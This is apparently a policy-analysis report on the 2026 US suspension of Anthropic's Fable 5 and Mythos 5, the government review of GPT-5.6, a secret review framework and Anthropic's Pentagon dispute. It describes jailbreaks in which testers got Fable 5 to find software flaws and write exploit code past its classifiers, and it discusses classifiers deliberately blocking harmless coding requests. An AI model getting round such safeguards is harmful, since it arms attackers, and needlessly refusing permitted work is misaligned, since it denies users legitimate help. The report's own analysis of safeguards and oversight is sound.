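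Anthropic credited several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others, but Anthropic and the government seem to have understood that collaboration differently. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to The Washington Post. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

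The government therefore had real influence over the list, but no published rule specified when Anthropic needed its approval or what would disqualify a partner. The additions damaged trust. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

### What testers found before the release

In the same June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to the public would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic later said it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch. Rapid progress is plausible, but officials who had read the June 2 statement had good reason to ask what had changed since then.

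Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it only to trusted partners. On Fable 5, a program monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the request. If a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to investigate misuse.

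Those classifiers mattered because the underlying capability was strong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On another test of attack-building, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, though on average only after 27 turns. Anthropic's own compliance framework placed the model in the lower of two tiers of cyber risk. The company chose to add further safeguards anyway, so it largely decided for itself how strong they should be.

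On launch day, CyberScoop noted that Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, but had not mentioned partial ones. The system card, however, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a jailbreak within a few hours that made Fable 5 answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, AISI's testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

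AISI warned that these results were interim and that its compressed test did not compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models. Anthropic disclosed an important weakness but released the model while AISI was still testing it, before learning how serious the weakness was.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also informed the US government of the planned launch several times, and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

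### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, a launch partner in Glasswing, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Soon after the release, Amazon's researchers found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic what its researchers had found.

According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested that he tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. A source quoted by Politico said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How a warning from Amazon led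 the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes both possibilities. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials, but what they reported has not become public.

On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Decoder instead reports that the deadline came after the formal order, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m. in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national, or anyone abroad, could use either model. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply.

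The order still allowed Americans to use both models. But US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also applied to foreign customers in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. By 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

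Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a group of government-approved American organisations. Semafor counted more than 100 of them, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). The government lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. NDTV reported that foreign partners, including the European Commission, still did not know when they would get Mythos 5 back.

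### The evidence on each side

The public learned the government's reasons mostly from others. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Sacks wrote on X that a credible partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used it, but Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

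The government never published Amazon's report, a technical assessment of its own, the standard that Fable 5 had failed, or any evidence of Chinese use. When it lifted the controls, Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, but the government did not publish that analysis either.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models, and that several of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's most worrying result was the code that exploited a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce an equivalent. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that made Mythos special.

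This is a marginal-risk argument, and a strong one on the reported findings. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and gave no details of the set-up, but people outside the company reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report unpaid at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her view that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day and had not unlocked the model's most powerful abilities.

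About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and building attacks but "not uniquely good" at it. Anthropic's own data don't support a claim that strong. Mythos 5 far outperformed the company's next-best public model in the Firefox test, and a jailbreak that gave attackers all of that added capability would have been serious.

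Anthropic's comparison cannot rule out such a jailbreak, because it covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and a determined attacker might have got more. AISI's result is more worrying on this point, since its testers had obtained help with exploitation and, at times, several steps of an attack. Anthropic had published that result three days before the order. The result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later view that all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were minor. Yet the published accounts of the government's decision focus on Amazon's report and give no sign that officials relied on AISI's result.

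The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government laboratory that tests frontier models, was also suited to settling the matter. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that the government had found inadequate, but the public has only Anthropic's account of their findings.

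### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one technique and does not measure how often the classifier would stop a variation on it or a different approach, such as AISI's. The practical gain may also be small, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws.

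A stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate requests from ordinary users, because a request to find a software flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to repair it or attack it. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, since a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only this harmless material. The new classifier widened the margin, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging but did not publish how many more.

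Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour Amazon had found, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the specific technique, but the model became worse for defenders, as she had predicted. The classifier gave the government a visible fix that justified lifting the order, but it is much less certain that it made the public any safer.

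### How serious was the jailbreak?

The two sides argued about severity without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since proposed one, drafted with feedback from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the results. On the published facts, Amazon's finding would come out roughly as follows:

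| Criterion | Question | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | For how many different targets and tasks does it work? | Several flaws, but mostly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Simple to prompt, though people did some of the work by hand |
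| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Very easily, since it was simple and soon public |

The last two scores would be fairly high, but they would not affect the result, because Anthropic's draft rates a finding CJS-0 whenever it scores zero for capability gain. This is sensible up to a point, since tricking a model into doing what every other model can do causes no harm, however easy the trick is.

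But it means that the result depends almost entirely on the comparison with other models. If Fable 5 had done even slightly better than they did, the other three criteria would have counted, and the same finding might have looked quite serious. Whoever runs the comparison therefore largely decides the result, and Anthropic ran it in June.

Assessors can raise a score but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and has no quick fix, and Moussouris described this one in similar terms. A cautious assessor might therefore have scored Amazon's finding above zero, but only a very different reading of the evidence would put it at the top of the scale.

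The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. That score is accurate for a single known flaw, but over many releases the scale is open to the same ratchet objection as the marginal-risk comparison for gpt-oss.

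*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, while Fable 5 was still offline, proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models across the industry and match the response to the severity. Its four criteria resemble Anthropic's, but one of them, depth, distinguishes jailbreaks that work only for a single answer from those that also work for long autonomous tasks. That would capture what was troubling about AISI's result. The proposal would also remove a conflict of interest, since developers have an incentive to judge jailbreaks of their own models as minor.

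Anthropic already reports in similar terms. It wrote in its September system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That does not rule out high-severity jailbreaks.

### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended, some of which extended work it was already doing:

- **Early access:** Designated agencies can test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic will assign technical staff to help them.
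- **Information:** Anthropic will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- **Research:** It will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
- **Common standards:** It will work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

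Lutnick's letter to the company reportedly contained similar terms. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to collaborate on future releases and to report malicious activity.

None of the four commitments formally gives the government a veto, but a company that has already lost its best models for more than two weeks will find it hard to ignore an objection. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. Another person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out, but the government was still working out which models the order would cover.

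American agencies gained more access, but outside testing did not increase overall. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AISI before its release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, and its findings were the most informative public evidence about the safeguards on Fable 5.

### Was the order justified?

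Much of the case for the order came from Anthropic. It had spent two months warning that abilities like those of Mythos were too dangerous for general use, and a week before the launch it wrote that adequate safeguards did not exist. AISI then bypassed some of the new safeguards within hours. When a major investor in Anthropic also reported a bypass, officials had good reason to take it seriously before anyone had measured it. Waiting risked an irreversible attack on a hospital or a bank, while Anthropic could restore a suspended service within a day.

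The administration also presented the order as a last resort. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused and that they had then acted reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. This criticism is fair, because Anthropic knew about Amazon's finding and a voluntary pause of a day or two would have harmed it much less than the order did. But officials were asking it to withdraw a product used by a very large number of people, and they had explained their evidence only verbally.

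The most basic complaint against the order is that it rested on no stated standard. Anthropic objected that a rule against narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing new models, because all current models have them. CNAS points out that in April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and the government did not use export controls against OpenAI. Officials told Axios the difference was that other models were less capable than Mythos. That could be a workable standard, under which models above a certain level of capability must resist jailbreaks better than others. If the government had published it in advance, Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 against it, and outsiders could have asked whether Amazon's finding involved abilities above that level.

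Anthropic also had no proper hearing. It could argue by phone with the officials who were about to decide, but they gave it no written account of their case, and it had no neutral body to appeal to before the order took effect. Anthropic had read Amazon's report, but could only assume that the government was relying on it. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. An emergency may justify acting first and hearing the company afterwards, but it does not explain why the government published no reasons in the 18 days that followed, or later.

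The order also did not fit the danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet the order applied only to foreigners. It removed the risk only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose cyber safeguards Anthropic had deliberately lifted for its partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from the companies using it for defence. Suspicion about some of those partners might have been a reason, but the government did not say so publicly. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

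Some observers suspected a political motive. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over how the Defense Department could use its models, and Sacks had accused the company of exaggerating AI risks to win favourable regulation. Axios quoted a source who said that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris to review Amazon's report had made matters worse, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics had no bearing on whether she had read the report correctly, so the decision would be seriously flawed if they influenced it.

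Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier dispute, and some evidence supports him. Later in June the government also asked OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the same administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme concern for national security. Nobody outside the government has enough evidence to settle the question. A public explanation of why Fable 5 failed and what it had to do to pass would have made the suspicion of a connection much easier to test.

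The government heard about the jailbreak because Amazon's researchers had tested the model and Amazon's chief executive spoke openly about the result. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. It may discourage their partners too. Some Amazon employees were already joking that their company had "snitched", and one engineer told Herrera and Nolan that others regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

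## GPT-5.6 and US government checks before release

The government acted against Fable 5 only after the public had begun using it. Ten days earlier, on June 2, 2026, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which let officials examine the most capable models before anyone outside the developer used them. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 before they finished, so the government reviewed that model without an agreed procedure.

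### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The part of the order that deals with new models is concerned with one danger, cyberattacks. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for four steps:

- **Benchmark:** Agencies develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
- **Designation:** The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models".
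- **Early access:** Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
- **Partners:** The developer and the government work together to select the partners that get the model early, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, not when the public does, a difference news reports often miss. If the partners then need six weeks to repair their systems, the public waits about ten weeks in total. PixelMind AI's *Trump's AI Executive Order Lands Thursday With a 90-Day Pre-Release Window*, a summary of reporting by Axios, says an earlier draft asked for access 90 days before public release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and others wanted closer to 14. The final figure looks like a compromise, but it is counted back from the date the partners get the model.

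The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The NSA suits this narrow focus because few agencies know more about cyberattacks. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian standards body, and that developers may not know in advance whether a classified test will cover their model. The NSA was also already using Mythos, so it has its own interest in getting such models early.

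All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration gave up little by accepting this limit. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and that the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

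A later section of the order preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's control over exports, which the department used against Fable 5 on June 12. Another provision prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court. A developer could not sue under the order, for example, if a 30-day review lasted 50 days.

### The request to OpenAI

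OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the Fable 5 shutdown and had previewed its abilities for them. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one that handles science and technology policy, asked the company to start with a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman on June 24 and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios' source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

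Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI had concluded under its own Preparedness Framework that Sol, the strongest version, was below the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own system and look for weaknesses, and it planned two more weeks of human testing.

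Both judgments may have been right, because OpenAI measured the model against Critical, the top level of its own scale, while the government compared it with Mythos. But the government could now delay a model that had passed its developer's own test, using criteria the developer had not seen in writing.

The preview began on June 26. Accounts of who chose the partners differ. OpenAI announced that it had shared their participation with the government, and said it sent names to officials, who gave feedback. But in a memo to staff quoted by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo probably describes the process more accurately, since employees needed to know what they could promise customers. However, Altman had some reason to present an unpopular delay as the government's decision.

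OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default". It said it accepted the preview because this was the strongest path to wider availability within weeks.

### CAISI's tests and the July launch

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the talks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026).

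On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced a release date that night. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began and close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had told staff to expect.

A two-week review is a small burden if it leads to improvements in a model that may help attackers. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, which suggests that officials did more than delay the launch. But neither Axios nor The Next Web reported what the changes were or what CAISI had found. The changes might have fixed a serious weakness, or they might mainly have reassured officials. With Fable 5, people could at least read a summary of the UK AISI's findings and judge how worrying they were.

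A negotiation between one company and several senior officials worked in July, but agencies did not finish the government's framework until August. The Next Web therefore gave the process too much credit when it concluded that the framework had worked in its first real use.

CAISI could test GPT-5.6 without new legal power because it works through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The agreements let government scientists test powerful models but do not give CAISI a veto over releases.

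Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a short news digest, reports that the centre has since stopped publishing its assessments and has no permanent head. (The extra "S" comes from the centre's new name, which replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence".) One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Former officials said staff had recently started reporting informally to a White House office. If so, CAISI's scientists may find it harder to deliver an unwelcome result, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

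### Whether a company can refuse

The White House objected to reports that it had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, adding that testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary.

This is a fair description of the June 2 order in legal terms. But a company can feel bound by a request if it expects to suffer for refusing, and OpenAI had just seen this happen to a competitor. OpenAI's preview began exactly two weeks after the order against Fable 5.

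Commentators with quite different politics concluded that the US government had created a de facto approval system for frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of the debate, argues that the June 2 order actually set up an involuntary system of preapproval, and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

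Fear of an export order can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI was cooperating before the government had issued one. Developers also want to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a person familiar with the discussions quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Ropes & Gray says that voluntary schemes tend to become a standard of care once most of an industry has joined. A developer that stayed out would look careless if criminals later misused its model.

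OpenAI had planned an open launch but described the limited preview as a faster path to wide availability. That could only be true if launching against the government's wishes might have led to something worse. A company could go to court if that happened, and Just Security's argument suggests that it might well win. But developers replace their models so quickly that the model could be out of date before the company won.

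Anthropic, the only developer known to have refused such a request, lost Fable 5 for 18 days. No company has yet refused a request made before a launch, so nobody knows whether the government would accept a refusal then.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

A week after the GPT-5.6 launch, CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the government's role was growing (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen which organisations got their strongest cybersecurity models, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme. One of CNBC's sources said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases of this kind.

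The approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the administration had launched that week. This goes beyond the June 2 order, under which the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes but has no role in deciding who can use a model.

A White House official again denied that the government approves releases, and told CNBC that decisions on their "timing and scope" rest entirely with the companies. This is hard to reconcile with CNBC's account, since the choice of users is a large part of a release's scope. The denial might be literally true if officials only give feedback and companies always follow it. For GPT-5.6, however, Altman's memo supports CNBC's account.

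CNBC's sources also made a prediction, which may have come only partly true. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page invited security teams and life scientists to apply for access through the company's own verification programmes. The page does not mention government approval for these programmes, though it notes that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government approved. Anthropic may still consult officials about applicants. In September, it said it was coordinating with the government on wider access to Mythos 5.1.

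Being chosen as a partner can be worth a lot of money, because a bank or software company with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can. Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered market in which some firms regularly see the best models first. The Center for American Progress worries about political favoritism, and gives the hypothetical example of officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election while rejecting the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has produced evidence of such favoritism, but the government has published neither its criteria nor a list of partners, so outsiders would struggle to tell an honest selection from a corrupt one.

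### The August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Nvidia, but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, though an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

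What the public knows about the contents therefore comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports the following:

- **Coverage:** A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- **Security:** During the 30-day review, the model sits in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
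- **Reviewers:** Officials from several parts of the government take part, and no single office is in charge.
- **Timing:** Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to the version they will release.

Testing a nearly final version and keeping strict logs would both improve on what outside reviewers usually get. Testing a nearly final version avoids the problem METR had with gpt-oss, where it reviewed experiments on a different model. Strict logs should also make developers less afraid of leaks. Shared responsibility makes it harder for one official to favour or punish a company, but a developer with a complaint may not know whom to address.

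The framework's largest gap is that it excludes open models, whose weights nobody can recall, and expressly leaves them unrestricted after release. By July, open models also performed nearly as well as the leading closed ones. CNBC reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

The exclusion has a practical reason. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that a scheme based on cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese models, whose developers do not need Washington's goodwill. But this does not explain why American open models are also exempt. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration was more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Officials may not have settled the question, since they told companies at the August briefing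 that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

Officials also told companies that they would hold a public event about the framework later in August, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The framework's text was still private in September, when groups from the left and the right jointly asked for its release. It remained private on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

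The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. On December 3, officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they agreed on for auditors, board committees and internal controls, but does not mention the framework. The accord and the framework therefore seem to operate in parallel, with no public explanation of how an auditor's findings would affect a government review.

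### The UK institute's missed review

Conner's question about foreign governments was based on a real case. In September, Anthropic decided to release Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to a set of American organisations, but it did not explain why access was restricted to them.

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official confirms the policy and says the administration wants to secure American systems before partners receive the models and takes this approach with "every new frontier model". A British official also confirmed the request, according to Business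 Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not immediately comment, so the link between the request and its decision on Mythos 5.1 is likely but unconfirmed.

AISI keeps some access under the policy. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. British officials played down the dispute and said they were working closely with the United States.

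The American position is understandable if the aim is to repair government systems before more people can use a powerful hacking tool. That aim is a weaker reason to keep the model from AISI, which was looking for ways to make such models safer. The two governments could also test at the same time. If the US government uses its full 30 days first, AISI may get only a few days before the launch, or none.

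The loss also affects people outside Britain. tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, noted that Fable 5.1, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.1, was available to paying users there. People in many countries could therefore use Fable 5.1, while only American agencies had been able to examine the less restricted Mythos 5.1. Those agencies have published much less about their findings than AISI has.

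### Secrecy, criteria and appeal

The government has good reasons to keep its benchmark secret. If it published the benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hostile states would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons don't justify secrecy about how long a review may take, who can become a trusted partner or which official settles a disagreement.

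Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their attack tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The screen would flag some harmless models, but developers could use it to plan their launches.

Smaller companies have the most to gain from this. The three largest developers helped shape the framework, while companies without an invitation did not know what was in it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this complaint especially on behalf of open-source developers, who were largely left out of the preview. Semafor reported a related worry in the industry that companies might not volunteer for a review they know nothing about. The day before the briefing, a White House official had told Axios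 that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three. Many small developers would fall below the threshold anyway. The secrecy most hurts companies about to cross it for the first time, because they have to plan a launch without knowing the rules their established rivals have read.

People who want very different rules dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable federal rules, objected in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues against regulation, expected the system to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has complained that the US now regulates AI without clear,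 transparent rules. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process" when it launched the GPT-5.6 preview.

Companies have no appeal partly because the process is called voluntary. A company can try to challenge a formal order in court because it has a document, a date and a legal basis to contest. If an official asks for a delay by phone, the company has almost nothing to challenge. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

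The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever a president does so. Such an openly mandatory system would give the government more formal power than the June 2 order does, but a developer would know when the government had used that power and could ask a judge whether the reasons were good enough.

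## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the terms of use

The US government wanted tighter limits on who could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but a few months earlier it had clashed with Anthropic because it wanted looser limits on its own use of Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Claude and demanded the right to use it for anything the law allowed. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. By December 2026, two federal courts had reached opposite results, and the dispute was unresolved.

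### What the military had licensed

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

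Claude Gov had fewer safeguards than the commercial version. Its monitoring could not block requests and only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The usage policy for the military, the terms a customer accepts, was also looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis, and weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target and launch a strike on its own.

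These two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not read the department's prompts or otherwise directly see how the department used Claude, and it could not change or shut off a model already running on military systems. Such terms restrain a licensee that intends to follow them, but a developer in Anthropic's position would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or an admission.

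### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which left little room for compromise.

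Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could be grave. It defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about people than its user intended.

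Testers could check the claim about weapons. The claim about surveillance is largely a judgment about what the law should forbid. AI developers have no special authority on that question, though they may notice gaps in the law before legislators do. Amodei told officials that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its reasons for refusing were not purely technical.

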